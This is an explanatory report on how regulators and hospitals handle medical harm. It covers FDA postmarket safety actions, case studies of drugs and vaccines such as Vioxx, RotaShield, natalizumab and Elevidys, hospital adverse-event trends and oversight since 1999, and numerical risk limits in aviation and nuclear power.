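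*From Signal to Certainty*, a paper by lung specialists (Cazzola, Stolz and colleagues, 2026), gives an example of what a second trial can reveal. Itepekimab is an experimental drug for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung disease that makes breathing difficult. In one large trial it reduced flare-ups by 27 percent compared with a placebo, but in a parallel trial it had no significant effect. Cazzola and colleagues think a single trial can be enough when a drug has a large effect and a well-understood mechanism, but COPD drugs rarely have either.

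Their main concern is ineffective drugs, not dangerous ones, but the two problems overlap because any side effects of a useless drug are harm without benefit. Suppose that only 10 of every 100 drugs entering final trials work, that a trial detects a working drug 90 percent of the time, and that a useless drug has a 2.5 percent chance of passing. Requiring one successful trial would approve about nine working drugs and two useless ones. Requiring two would approve about eight working drugs and almost no useless ones. The gap narrows if most candidates work, or if the confirmatory evidence would usually reveal the ones that don't.

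Fewer trials could also mean fewer chances to notice side effects. If two trials would each have given the drug to 1,500 patients, dropping one reduces the chance of seeing a harm that affects 1 in 1,000 users from 95 to 78 percent. For a harm that affects 1 in 10,000, the chance falls from 26 to 14 percent. Even two trials would usually miss the rarer harm, so the drop in detection would mostly affect harms of intermediate frequency, which two trials would probably have caught.

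Drugs approved through the FDA's expedited pathways more often need safety actions afterward, such as new warnings, than drugs approved in the standard way, according to *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval*. Thinner evidence may explain part of the difference, but many of the expedited drugs also treat serious diseases for which doctors accept more toxic drugs.

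A modest increase in residual harm seems likely if companies respond to the new default by testing drugs in fewer people. The FDA could prevent much of it by insisting on enough safety data, but whether it does depends on how its reviewers apply the policy. Prasad and Makary had both left their posts by the time of the June draft, and Gardner (2026) reported in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner* that the agency was again under an acting commissioner in December 2026.

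## What happens when a drug proves more harmful after approval?

Regulators usually add a stronger warning and rarely withdraw the drug. As with approval, their decision depends on how many people the drug harms, how ill its users are, and what other treatments those users have. The drugs that regulators knowingly leave on sale are therefore evidence of how much harm they tolerate.

### How often it happens

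*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed all 222 new drugs and biological products that the FDA approved from 2001 through 2010. It counted withdrawals over safety, new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a drug's label) and safety communications (public alerts). Over a median follow-up of 11.7 years, 71 of the products (32 percent) had at least one such event. The first event typically came 4.2 years after approval.

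Of the 123 events, 61 were boxed warnings, 59 were safety communications and three were withdrawals. About a third of new drugs turned out to have a risk serious enough for a new warning or alert, but little more than 1 percent were withdrawn. These figures don't show how many people the drugs harmed, since a warning may follow a handful of cases or thousands.

Late discoveries are unsurprising because most of the main trials behind approvals enroll fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to Medical Xpress' *Safety events common for pharmaceuticals and biologics after FDA approval* (2017). Safety events were about twice as frequent among products with accelerated approval, which the FDA grants on early signs of benefit, and among those it approved close to its review deadline. Reviewers may miss things when they hurry to meet a deadline, but products reviewed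 in under 200 days had fewer than half as many events as the rest, perhaps because the clearest applications are also the quickest to review.

Cancer drugs with accelerated approval have an even higher rate of later safety actions. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* found at least one for 36 of 52 such drugs, though it also counted less prominent label warnings, which made up most of the total. Six drugs received new boxed warnings and two left the market over safety.

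### How suspected harms come to light

Regulators rely heavily on spontaneous reports from doctors, patients and companies who suspect that a drug caused an injury. Countries set up systems to collect these reports after the sedative thalidomide caused severe limb defects in thousands of babies. The Netherlands, the United Kingdom and Denmark were the first, in the 1960s, according to *Pharmacists’ Experiences on Adverse Drug Reactions in Saudi Arabia*.

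The reports alone can't show how often a drug causes harm, so analysts often compare the reports for different drugs. If liver failure makes up 5 percent of the reports about one drug and 0.5 percent of the reports about all others, its share is ten times what would be expected. But publicity can also prompt more reports, and the disease being treated may cause the same injury.

Most suspected reactions never reach the database. Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies and found that a median of 94 percent of reactions went unreported, as did 95 percent of serious ones, according to *Mining Patients' Narratives in Social Media for Pharmacovigilance*. Reporting rates vary widely. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study in which the national system had received reports of only 4 percent of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction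 that destroys the skin. Staff at an Australian hospital had reported 71.6 percent of severe skin reactions. On the emergency ward studied in *Adverse Drug Reactions in a Tertiary Care Emergency Medicine Ward*, only two of 146 reactions led to a formal report.

Because reporting rates vary so much, no fixed multiplier can correct the count. Fifty reports would mean about 1,250 cases at the Canadian reporting rate but only 70 at the Australian one. But if a drug causes 1,000 cases of an injury that hardly anyone gets otherwise, a system that misses 95 percent of them will receive 50 reports, which is plenty to reveal the problem.

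### Rofecoxib: five years on the market

Rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, was a painkiller for arthritis and other pain. The FDA approved it in May 1999, and about 20 million Americans took it. It did less damage to the stomach than older anti-inflammatory drugs.

The first strong evidence of harm came from a trial that Merck ran to prove that advantage. Bombardier and colleagues (2000) gave 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis either rofecoxib, at twice the usual maximum long-term dose, or naproxen, an older painkiller. Rofecoxib halved the rate of ulcers, bleeds and similar events, from 45 to 21 per 1,000 patients a year. But 20 patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with four on naproxen. (The published paper gave 17, because it left out three late cases.)

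Merck argued that naproxen had protected patients' hearts, as aspirin does. To explain the whole difference, naproxen would have had to prevent about 80 percent of heart attacks, while aspirin prevents perhaps a quarter to a third. Jüni and colleagues (2004) later pooled the trials in the order their results became available. By the end of 2000, rofecoxib was already associated with 2.3 times as many heart attacks as the comparison treatments, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.2 to 4.3. Jüni and colleagues concluded that Merck should have withdrawn the drug several years earlier.

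The FDA added the heart findings to rofecoxib's label in April 2002 but left the drug on sale. Another Merck trial tested whether rofecoxib could prevent growths in the bowel. It compared the drug with a placebo, so a protective effect of the comparison treatment could not explain a difference in heart problems. Bresalier and colleagues (2005) reported 15.0 heart attacks, strokes and other clotting events per 1,000 patients a year on rofecoxib and 7.8 on the placebo. The trial's findings led Merck to withdraw the drug worldwide in September 2004, more than five years after its approval.

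Estimates of the total harm depend on which comparison researchers extrapolate from. David Graham, a drug safety official at the FDA, and his colleagues studied 1.4 million members of the Kaiser Permanente health plan in California who had taken anti-inflammatory drugs. They compared 8,143 members who had serious coronary heart disease with similar members who did not. The odds of having the disease were 59 percent higher for rofecoxib users than for users of celecoxib, a related painkiller. Graham first used this comparison to estimate about 28,000 excess heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths nationwide through 2003.

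His better-known estimate of 88,000 to 140,000 excess cases of serious heart disease, published in 2005, combines the higher relative risks from Merck's own trials with the 106.7 million American prescriptions for rofecoxib and the rate of heart attacks among people who take such painkillers. A cruder calculation gives about 64,000 extra events, if each prescription lasted a month (about 8.9 million patient-years in total) and the drug caused 7.2 extra events per 1,000 patients a year, as in the bowel trial. But that trial excluded people who had recently had a heart attack or stroke, so ordinary users were probably at greater risk.

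Graham told the Senate that 30 to 40 percent of the people affected had probably died. In the Kaiser study, 27 percent of the cases were fatal. Applying these shares to his published range of excess cases gives an estimate of 24,000 to 56,000 deaths. The number is very uncertain, but even the lowest estimate of excess cases would make rofecoxib one of the most harmful drugs of recent decades.

The FDA had seen a warning sign, but it thought the evidence ambiguous and was slow to resolve it. It did not knowingly accept tens of thousands of deaths in exchange for fewer stomach ulcers. Its advisers' vote after the withdrawal is better evidence of how much harm they would tolerate. In February 2005, knowing the placebo results, they voted 17 to 15 that rofecoxib could return to the market, though Merck never brought it back. The FDA kept celecoxib on sale with a boxed warning.

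### RotaShield: one infant in 10,000

In August 1998, the FDA licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which is a common cause of severe diarrhea in young children. In the trials before licensing, intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into the next and blocks it, occurred in five of 10,054 vaccinated infants and one of 4,633 infants on a placebo. The difference could easily have been due to chance, but the label included it and health officials watched for more cases.

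By early July 1999 the national reporting system for vaccines had received 15 reports of intussusception, 11 of them in infants who had received a dose within the previous week. Doctors had given about 1.5 million doses, and the CDC calculated that, at the usual rate, 14 to 16 infants would have had intussusception by chance in the week after a dose. The lower count would be reassuring only if doctors had reported nearly every case, which was unlikely, and early data from California and Minnesota also suggested an increased risk. On July 16, less than 11 months after licensing, the CDC recommended suspending use of the vaccine. The manufacturer withdrew it in October.

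Murphy and colleagues (2001) then compared 429 infants who had had intussusception with 1,763 who had not. The odds of intussusception were about 22 times as high three to 14 days after the first dose. They estimated one extra case for every 4,670 to 9,474 vaccinated infants, and experts who later reviewed the evidence settled on about 1 in 10,000. Doctors can usually treat intussusception with an enema or surgery, and all of the first 15 infants recovered, though eight needed an operation.

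In the United States, the vaccine would probably have prevented far more hospital stays than it caused. Tucker and colleagues (1998) had estimated that vaccinating one year's newborns would avoid 34,000 hospitalizations for rotavirus. At a risk of 1 in 10,000, the same program would have caused about 390 intussusceptions, or roughly one for every 90 hospitalizations avoided. Health officials still gave up the vaccine. They didn't yet have the lower risk estimate, American children rarely died of rotavirus because hospitals could rehydrate them, and a vaccine that injured healthy babies might have put parents off other vaccines.

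Officials have since accepted a smaller risk of the same injury. The FDA licensed two new rotavirus vaccines in 2006 and 2008, each after a trial of more than 60,000 infants. Later studies found that these vaccines also cause intussusception. The CDC puts the risk at between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 100,000 American infants, and both vaccines stayed on the market.

### Natalizumab: withdrawn and brought back

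Natalizumab, the multiple sclerosis drug whose users said they would accept a sizable risk of a fatal brain infection, was off the market for 15 months because of that infection, PML. The FDA approved it in November 2004. In February 2005 the manufacturers suspended it after learning that two patients in a long-running trial had developed PML and one had died. Two cases were enough to cause alarm because PML almost never occurs in people with healthy immune systems.

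The companies then offered examinations to people who had recently taken the drug in trials. Yousry and colleagues (2006) reported on 3,116 of them, who had received an average of 17.9 monthly doses. They confirmed three cases, including one in a patient with Crohn's disease, a bowel disorder. Two of the patients died and the third was left disabled. The risk was therefore about 1 in 1,000, but with so few cases the confidence interval ran from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 360.

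The benefits were also large. In a two-year trial of 942 patients, Polman and colleagues (2006) found that disability worsened in 17 percent of those on natalizumab and 29 percent of those on a placebo. That is about 120 fewer patients getting worse per 1,000, compared with roughly one extra case of PML per 1,000. In March 2006 the FDA's advisers voted 12 to 0 to let the drug return, and in June the agency did so with restrictions. Doctors, pharmacies, infusion centers and patients all had to register, and doctors had to check patients regularly for signs of PML. The FDA recommended the drug mainly for patients who had not responded to other treatments or could not tolerate them, and told doctors not to combine it with other drugs that affect the immune system.

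The risk was about twice the estimate. Bloomgren and colleagues (2012) reported that 212 of 99,571 treated patients had developed PML by February 2012, or 2.1 per 1,000. But by then doctors could test for antibodies to the virus that causes it. Patients without antibodies had a risk of at most 0.09 per 1,000. The risk was about 11 per 1,000 for patients who had antibodies, had previously taken immune-suppressing drugs and had been on natalizumab for more than two years. The FDA left the drug on sale and let patients and doctors decide with better information.

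### Elevidys: halted for everyone, resumed for some

Elevidys is a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited disease that gradually destroys the muscles, almost always in boys. It uses a modified virus to carry instructions for a shortened version of the missing muscle protein. Patients receive it once, so doctors cannot stop the treatment if something goes wrong.

According to NeurologyLive (2025), the FDA gave Elevidys accelerated approval in June 2023 for boys who could still walk. In 2024 the agency gave it full approval for that group and extended accelerated approval to boys who could not. The evidence of benefit was disputed. In a placebo-controlled trial of 125 boys, the treated group did slightly better on the main measure of movement after a year, but the difference could have been due to chance. A senior FDA official overruled the agency's reviewers to allow the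 wider use.

In March 2025 the manufacturer, Sarepta (2025), reported the first death from liver failure, after more than 800 patients had received the therapy. Liver injury was a known side effect, but no earlier case had been fatal. The patient's recent viral infection might have contributed to his death. By June a second boy had died of liver failure. Both boys had lost the ability to walk, and BioSpace's *Lack of Transparency Tarnishes Sarepta’s Sheen as Patient Deaths Trigger FDA Battle* reports that on June 15 Sarepta stopped shipments for patients who could not walk.

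A third patient died after receiving an experimental Sarepta therapy that used the same virus for another muscle disease. On July 18 the FDA, by then led by Marty Makary, asked the company to stop all shipments of Elevidys. Sarepta at first refused, then agreed to stop from July 22. By the end of the month it had resumed shipments for boys who could walk, on the FDA's recommendation. AABB's *Sarepta Resumes Select Gene Therapy Shipments Following FDA Recommendation* (2025) reports that American and Brazilian authorities had concluded the death of an 8-year-old in Brazil was unrelated to Elevidys.

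Besides the medical evidence, the agency faced pressure from patient groups and conservatives, who attacked Vinay Prasad, the FDA official overseeing gene therapies. He left after the agency reversed itself and returned soon afterward, according to Fierce Pharma's *Sarepta shares more Elevidys safety data*.

By July 22, 1,043 patients worldwide had received Elevidys. Two had died of liver failure, or about 1 in 520, but with so few deaths the true rate could be anywhere from 1 in 4,300 to 1 in 140. The risk for boys who could not walk was clearly higher than that average, but it is hard to say by how much. Only 107 of them had received it in the United States outside trials, compared with 552 who could walk. Dividing the two deaths by 107 would overstate the risk, because the FDA (2025) says the fatal cases came from both trials and ordinary use.

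If the two groups faced equal risks and made up the same shares of all treated patients as in those American figures, there would be about a 2.6 percent chance of both deaths falling in the smaller group. This is fairly good evidence that boys who cannot walk are at greater risk, but weaker evidence that the others are safe, because no deaths among 552 patients would still be consistent with a death rate of 1 in 180.

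Six other patients had died after treatment. Sarepta judged those deaths unrelated and attributed them to causes such as influenza and the progress of the disease. But patients have to take steroids to protect their livers, and the therapy's label, the FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* (2025), warns that fatal infections may occur because steroids and other drugs suppress the immune system. This doesn't show that the therapy contributed to any of the six deaths, but its role in a death from infection may be harder to rule out than the word "unrelated" suggests.

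In November 2025 the FDA added a boxed warning and withdrew approval for boys who cannot walk. It also required Sarepta to monitor about 200 patients for at least a year. That study should measure liver injury reasonably well, but if the risk of death were 1 in 500, it would have only a one-in-three chance of recording any deaths.

Sarepta hopes to win back the wider approval. It is testing whether sirolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system, can protect the livers of about 25 boys who cannot walk, according to Shapiro (2026), in *MDA 2026*. In August 2026 the company still expected results later that year. Even if sirolimus did nothing and the therapy killed 1 in 100 of these boys, there would be a 78 percent chance that none of 25 patients died. The trial could therefore support restoring the wider approval mainly by showing less liver injury overall.

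The therapy remains in use, and Sarepta (2026) reported sales of $98.1 million for the second quarter of 2026. Shapiro reports that after three years, treated boys scored more than four points higher on a movement scale than an outside group of untreated boys. This is more encouraging than the one-year result, but the comparison was not randomized, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

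### What the decisions have in common

| | Rofecoxib | RotaShield | Natalizumab | Elevidys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Adults in pain | Healthy infants | Adults with multiple sclerosis | Boys with muscular dystrophy |
| Estimated extra harm | 7 clotting events per 1,000 users a year | 1 bowel obstruction per 10,000 infants | 1 brain infection per 1,000 users over 18 months | 2 liver-failure deaths among 1,043 patients |
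| People exposed | About 20 million in the US | At least 500,000 | 3,116 examined; about 100,000 treated by 2012 | 1,043 by July 2025 |
| Time from approval to first halt | 5 years 4 months | Under 11 months | 3 months | 2 years |
| Outcome | Never returned | Never returned | Returned with restrictions | Still sold for boys who can walk |

The FDA allowed natalizumab for people with multiple sclerosis despite a PML risk of about 1 in 1,000, while health officials would not accept a 1 in 10,000 risk of intussusception from RotaShield in healthy infants. The difference in tolerated harm is more than tenfold, because PML often kills or disables, while most infants recover from intussusception. Natalizumab's users were already losing the ability to walk or see, and some had no other effective treatment, whereas nearly all of the infants would have been fine without the vaccine.

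Efalizumab, a drug for the skin disease psoriasis, also causes PML. Its manufacturer withdrew it in 2009 after three confirmed cases among tens of thousands of users, a lower overall rate than natalizumab's. Psoriasis can be miserable, but it rarely threatens life, and patients had several other drugs to choose from.

Elevidys only partly fits this pattern. Duchenne is fatal and has few treatments, which helps explain why the FDA let a therapy with a disputed benefit stay on sale. But the sicker boys were the ones who lost access. Their more severe disease did not justify a greater risk of liver failure from a therapy that nobody had yet shown to help them.

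Rofecoxib had a higher rate of serious harm than natalizumab, and many of its users could have taken another painkiller, perhaps with a drug to protect the stomach. It still stayed on the market for five years, probably because heart attacks are so common that a large increase can go unnoticed, while even a few cases of PML stand out. Its time on the market is therefore weak evidence that regulators deliberately tolerate more harm for arthritis than for multiple sclerosis.

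The decisions also depend on which country the regulator serves. Parashar and colleagues (2003) estimated that rotavirus killed about 440,000 children a year, nearly all of them in poor countries, and that about 1 in 293 children worldwide would die of it by the age of five. In poor countries, the benefits of a vaccine that caused a bowel obstruction in 1 child in 10,000 would have far outweighed the risk, even allowing for hospitals less able to treat the obstruction. But poorer countries did not take up RotaShield after the United States rejected it, and their children waited years for its successors.

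## Has hospital harm fallen since 1999, and who checks?

Some kinds of hospital harm have become less common since the Institute of Medicine published *To Err is Human*, but there is no good evidence that total harm has fallen much. Nobody has counted all harm in the same way over the whole period, and studies of parts of the period have produced conflicting results. Hospitals do most of the checking themselves, and they miss about half of the harm that outside reviewers find.

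### The same survey, ten years apart

The health department's inspector general has come closest to measuring the national rate twice. In 2010 HHS OIG published a study of 780 Medicare patients who had left hospital in October 2008, and it later studied 770 patients from October 2018. Both times, nurses searched the records with a trigger tool, and physicians then decided whether care had harmed the patient and whether better care would have prevented it. HHS OIG gives these results:

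| | October 2008 | October 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients harmed | 27% | 25% |
| Patients with harm that prolonged their stay, was permanent, needed life-saving treatment or contributed to death | 13% | 12% |
| Share of harm events judged preventable | 44% | 43% |
| Patients with harm that contributed to death | About 1.5% | 1.4% |

Chance alone could easily produce a two-point difference between samples of this size. The true change could be anything from a fall of about six percentage points to a rise of about two, so the surveys could have missed a moderate improvement.

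Two other differences may hide some progress. Medicare patients were sicker in 2018. The share with chronic kidney disease, for example, had risen from 12.3 to 24.5 percent, although better diagnosis may explain part of the increase. The reviewers had also begun to count more harm from failures to act. But the Institute of Medicine had called for errors to fall by at least half within five years, and these differences are unlikely to hide an improvement that large.

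The figures for deaths are much less certain. The 1.4 percent comes from 11 patients, so the true share could be from about 0.7 to 2.5 percent. Physicians judged seven of the 11 deaths preventable. Most of the patients had several serious illnesses, and HHS OIG acknowledges that harm may only have hastened some of the deaths.

### Falls in the harms on the list

*Temporal trends in rates of patient harm resulting from medical care* (Landrigan et al., 2010) examined whether harm fell between 2002 and 2007 at the ten North Carolina hospitals that James later included in his estimate. Nurses from inside and outside the hospitals reviewed the records. The inside reviewers found 25.1 harms per 100 admissions and no clear trend. Their best estimate was that harm fell 1 percent a year, with a confidence interval from a 6 percent fall to a 4 percent rise.

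The outside reviewers found that preventable harm fell by 8 percent a year, which would be about a third over five years, but that result narrowly missed statistical significance. The inside reviewers found no significant change in preventable harm.

A much larger study found clear improvement. Eldridge and colleagues (2022) used a federal monitoring system in which staff check patients' records for 21 specific harms, including falls, pressure ulcers and certain infections. They had data on 244,542 patients at 3,156 hospitals. Healthcare Dive reports the number of adverse events per 1,000 discharges:

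| Reason for hospital stay | 2010 | 2019 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 218 | 139 | −36% |
| Heart failure | 168 | 116 | −31% |
| Pneumonia | 195 | 119 | −39% |
| Major surgery | 204 | 130 | −36% |
| All other conditions | 70 (in 2012) | 70 | None |

After the researchers adjusted for differences in patients and hospitals, the rate fell by 5 to 7 percent a year in the first four groups and by about 3 percent a year in the last. An earlier study that used the same system found declines for heart attack and heart failure patients between 2005 and 2011, according to a summary by AHRQ PSNet (2014), a federal website on patient safety.

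These samples are too large for chance to explain the falls. However, an editorial published with the 2022 study complained that none of the rates had fallen by half, and that the study counted drug injuries only from digoxin (a heart drug), diabetes drugs and anticoagulants. This leaves out many drug injuries. In the inspector general's 2018 sample, 130 harm events involved medication, and the two most common types were delirium or other mental changes (28 cases) and low blood pressure (19). Many of those patients had taken opioids, which the monitoring system's drug measures did not cover.

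This probably explains much of the disagreement between the two sets of results. Hospitals got better at preventing well-known harms that they tracked and that Medicare had in some cases begun to penalize. The inspector general's reviewers counted any harm they could find, and that total hardly changed.

A study summarized in AHRQ PSNet's *A recent two-fold increase in medical adverse event deaths among US inpatients* (2022) found that deaths attributed to medical adverse events on death certificates rose by nearly 16 percent a year from 2014 to 2019. This may not mean that care became more harmful, because certificates record so few of the deaths linked to medical care that a change in how doctors fill them in could produce a rise of that size.

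### Why 23.6 percent is not a sixfold rise

David Bates, the safety researcher who had criticized the estimate of 106,000 deaths from drug reactions, led the most detailed recent study. *The Safety of Inpatient Health Care* (Bates and colleagues, 2023) reviewed a random sample of 2,809 admissions to 11 Massachusetts hospitals in 2018 and found at least one adverse event in 23.6 percent of admissions. Physicians judged 222 of the 978 events (22.7 percent) preventable and rated 316 as serious or worse.

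The New York study had found adverse events in only 3.7 percent of admissions in 1984. It would be wrong to conclude that hospitals have become six times as dangerous, for several reasons:

- Bates and colleagues counted milder harm that fell below the New York study's threshold.
- Trigger tools include many smaller clues that New York's 18 screening criteria left out.
- Electronic records contain more information than the paper files of 1984.
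- Hospitals now treat many healthier patients without admitting them. Mass General Brigham's *Findings from the SafeCare Study Underscore Importance of Patient Safety*, a statement from the hospital group that led the study, notes that the most severely ill are left in the wards.

Looking only at the worst harm doesn't make the two studies comparable, because the teams defined severity differently and had different doctors judge what was preventable. Preventable events rated serious or worse occurred in 1.0 percent of the Massachusetts admissions, about half the rate of preventable events in the earlier New York study (58 percent of 3.7 percent, or about 2.1 percent).

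Those judgments vary widely even between studies of the same year. Bates and colleagues rated 23 percent of events in 2018 as preventable, and the inspector general's physicians rated 43 percent. Bates and colleagues found one preventable death in 2,809 admissions, while the inspector general's physicians found seven among 770 Medicare patients, about 25 times the rate. Medicare patients are older and sicker, and chance matters when there are so few deaths, but the reviewers probably also applied different standards. *Variation in detected adverse events using trigger tools* reviewed studies in which the share of admissions with an adverse event ranged from 7 to 69 percent, and the preventable share from 7 to 93 percent. To measure a trend, researchers therefore need to use the same method, and ideally the same reviewers, for both periods.

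### Anesthesia

In *To Err is Human*, the Institute of Medicine cited anesthesia as proof that medicine could become much safer. It reported that deaths from anesthesia had fallen from about 2 per 10,000 anesthetics in the early 1980s to 1 per 200,000–300,000 by the late 1990s, which would be a 40- to 60-fold improvement.

Anesthesiologists had changed how they worked. In the 1970s Jeffrey Cooper, an engineer in Boston, and his colleagues collected accounts of 359 preventable incidents and found that human error was involved in 82 percent. Typical mistakes were failing to notice that a breathing tube had come loose and turning the wrong gas knob. Manufacturers redesigned their machines to make it harder to give a patient too little oxygen. In the mid-1980s Harvard's hospitals set minimum monitoring standards that required an anesthetist to stay in the room and continuously check the patient's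 breathing and circulation. The national society of anesthesiologists adopted similar standards in 1986.

New instruments also helped anesthesiologists notice problems sooner. A pulse oximeter, which clips onto a finger, shows within seconds if the oxygen in the blood is falling. A capnograph measures carbon dioxide in the breath, which reveals whether a breathing tube has gone into the gullet instead of the windpipe. Anesthesiologists also had a financial motive to make care safer, because their malpractice premiums were among the highest in medicine.

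The size of the improvement is much more doubtful. Robert Lagasse (2002), an anesthesiologist, examined 184,472 anesthetics given in the 1990s and found 14 deaths related to anesthesia, or about 1 in 13,000. That would be less than a threefold improvement on the Institute's starting figure of 1 in 5,000. Li and colleagues (2009) used death certificates to calculate a rate of about 1 death in 122,000 surgical hospital stays, but they would have missed any anesthesia death recorded under another cause.

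The Institute may have compared different kinds of patients. Eichhorn (1989) counted five deaths caused by anesthesia among about a million relatively healthy patients at Harvard's hospitals. That rate, 1 in 200,000, is the same as the Institute's later figure, but about three-quarters of those patients had their operations before the monitoring standards took effect. If the Institute's earlier figure covers all patients and its later one only healthy patients, much of the apparent improvement comes from that difference.

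Bainbridge and colleagues (2012) provide a longer view. They pooled 87 studies from around the world and estimated the number of deaths due solely to anesthesia:

- Before the 1970s: 357 per million anesthetics
- In the 1970s and 1980s: 52 per million
- In the 1990s and 2000s: 34 per million.

Anesthesia became roughly ten times safer, even though surgeons were operating on sicker patients. But most of the improvement came before the 1990s, and probably much of it before the monitoring standards, so the reforms that safety experts usually praise may explain only part of it.

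Trials cannot show how much the new instruments helped. Moller and colleagues (1993) randomly assigned 20,802 surgical patients to be monitored with or without a pulse oximeter. Staff with oximeters noticed far more episodes of low oxygen, but the two groups had similar rates of complications and death. But if anesthesia kills 1 patient in 10,000, each group would have had only about one such death, so the trial was too small to detect even a large reduction in those deaths. Oximeters became standard because they were cheap and harmless, and it was obvious how they could save a life.

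### What hospitals notice

The inspector general's staff asked hospitals whether they had known about the 299 harm events from October 2018, and received answers about 266. Hospitals had captured 94 of these events (35 percent) in their reporting or surveillance systems and had missed 49 percent. The answers were unclear for the other 16 percent.

In the 46 percent of missed cases that staff had not considered to be harm, they often saw the injury as a known complication or side effect. Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events* lists the other reasons they gave:

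- 20 percent were hard to distinguish from the patient's disease.
- 16 percent were events that the hospital did not normally record (Fierce Healthcare puts this at 18 percent). Several hospitals required staff to report only harm that led to serious injury or death.
- 8 percent should have been captured, according to the staff themselves.
- 4 percent came to light only after the patient had gone home.

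Hospitals were no better at capturing severe harm than temporary harm, and they were worse at capturing harm from surgery and other procedures.

Hospitals often did not investigate the events they captured. The inspector general had enough information about 48 of the 94 captured events to tell what happened next. Hospitals had investigated 17 of the 48, and 11 of those investigations led to changes such as staff training or closer monitoring. When hospitals did not investigate, they often said the harm was an expected risk of treatment or that they already knew the cause. They told patients about only about a third of the harm events, according to TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported*.

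The survey probably makes hospitals look somewhat worse than they were. The inspector general asked in 2023 about events from 2018, when staff may have since left and records may have become hard to find. If the 46 events with too little information led to improvements as often as the other 48, the total would rise from 11 to about 22 of the 266 events, which is still only 8 percent.

Hospitals seem to notice more harm than they used to. In 2012 the inspector general found that they missed 86 percent of harm events. Electronic monitoring could explain some of the improvement, since real-time systems flagged 40 percent of the events that hospitals captured in the later study.

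### Who checks the hospitals?

Hospitals must tell outsiders about some patient harm, but the rules cover little of it and hospitals often don't follow them. *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (Maxwell, 2025), a memo from the inspector general's office, examined the 94 harm events that hospitals had captured. Only 15 had to be reported to a state or to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, and hospitals had reported five of those. In October 2018, only 26 states and the District of Columbia had mandatory systems for reporting harm.

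One of the unreported events was the death of an 89-year-old patient who had come into hospital with abdominal pain and sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The patient needed surgery to remove dead tissue from the small intestine, but doctors delayed it for five days without good reason while the patient got worse. The patient died after further operations. The hospital had recorded the event, and state rules required it to tell the authorities, but its staff could not confirm that anyone had done so.

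Medicare's financial penalties also miss most harm. One policy reduces payments to hospitals with high rates of certain complications, and another denies hospitals extra payment for treating some of them. HHS OIG found that the first policy covered 5 percent of the harm events in its 2018 sample and the second covered 2 percent. The second depends on the hospital's own bills, and hospitals had correctly coded only one of the five events it should have applied to.

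Medicare requires hospitals to track harm and learn from it, and federal inspectors could check whether they do. CMS agreed in 2010 to write guidance telling inspectors how to check this, and was still considering how best to do so in 2022. It has since issued new guidance, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Adverse Events*. In July 2025 the inspector general asked CMS to make inspectors treat the requirement as a priority. CMS neither agreed nor disagreed, and the recommendation was closed in November 2025 without action. The inspector general listed its three other recommendations as still open, with progress reports due in October 2026 and February 2027. In two of them, it asks federal agencies to agree on a common definition of harm. Without one, hospitals can keep deciding for themselves what to count.

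CMS has meanwhile introduced a self-reported safety measure. In 2026 hospitals had to state for the first time whether they follow 25 practices, such as having senior leaders regularly review serious harm. Hospitals lose a quarter of their annual increase in Medicare payments if they do not answer, but there is no penalty for reporting that they follow none of the practices. The measure may push hospitals to adopt better habits, but it does not track whether fewer patients are harmed. A rule that CMS completed in 2024 is more promising for that purpose, because it requires hospitals to begin reporting rates of dangerously low and high blood sugar in 2026. These rates are calculated from electronic records, so they do not depend on a nurse or doctor deciding to file a report.

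In January 2026 the Joint Commission, which accredits most hospitals, removed 714 requirements from its hospital program and replaced its yearly safety goals with a shorter set of performance goals. It argued that many of the old requirements added paperwork without making care safer. That may be true, but it will be hard to tell without a reliable measure of harm.

The federal agency best placed to provide one has been shrinking. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) funds much of the country's patient safety research and runs the successor to the monitoring system that Eldridge and colleagues used. In March 2025 the health department announced that it would merge AHRQ into a new Office of Strategy, and the agency lost a large share of its staff in the layoffs that followed. In May the White House proposed cutting its budget by $129 million, about a third. Congress kept funding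 the agency in its 2026 spending law, with a much smaller cut. But with fewer staff, AHRQ may struggle to extend its measurements to the harms the old list of 21 left out.

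## Is the harm accepted for good reasons, or merely left in place?

Medicine has good reasons to run higher risks than aviation or nuclear power, but those reasons apply only to harm that comes with the best available treatment, not to harm from wrong doses, avoidable infections and needless delays. Hospitals have mostly failed to prevent that harm, and nobody decided it was worth accepting.

### Industries with explicit limits

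Özcan's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* says that government agencies commonly define acceptable levels of risk in the nuclear, aviation, food and pharmaceutical industries. The FDA judges each drug individually without setting a number, but aviation, nuclear power and British industry do use numbers.

*System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration for makers of large aircraft, sets the strictest limit. Any failure that would kill several people, normally with the loss of the aircraft, should have a probability of about one in a billion or less per flight hour, and no single fault should be able to cause it. For a failure that could kill or seriously injure a few people, the limit is about one in 10 million.

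The figure of one in a billion came from past accident rates. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, aircraft systems caused about a tenth of accidents, or four per 10 million flight hours. The target was to reduce this to less than one per 10 million hours. A typical large aircraft was assumed to have about 100 possible failures that could cause a fatal accident, and dividing the target equally among them gives one in a billion per flight hour for each.

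The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ties its limit to the risks people already face. Under a 1986 policy, a normally operating plant should add no more than 0.1 percent to its neighbors' risk of dying from cancer. About 620,000 Americans die of cancer each year, so the limit for an average neighbor is around 2 in a million a year. Operators must also keep radiation "as low as reasonably achievable", but the commission's draft rule would drop that requirement, Zhang reported in July (*NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards*, 2026).

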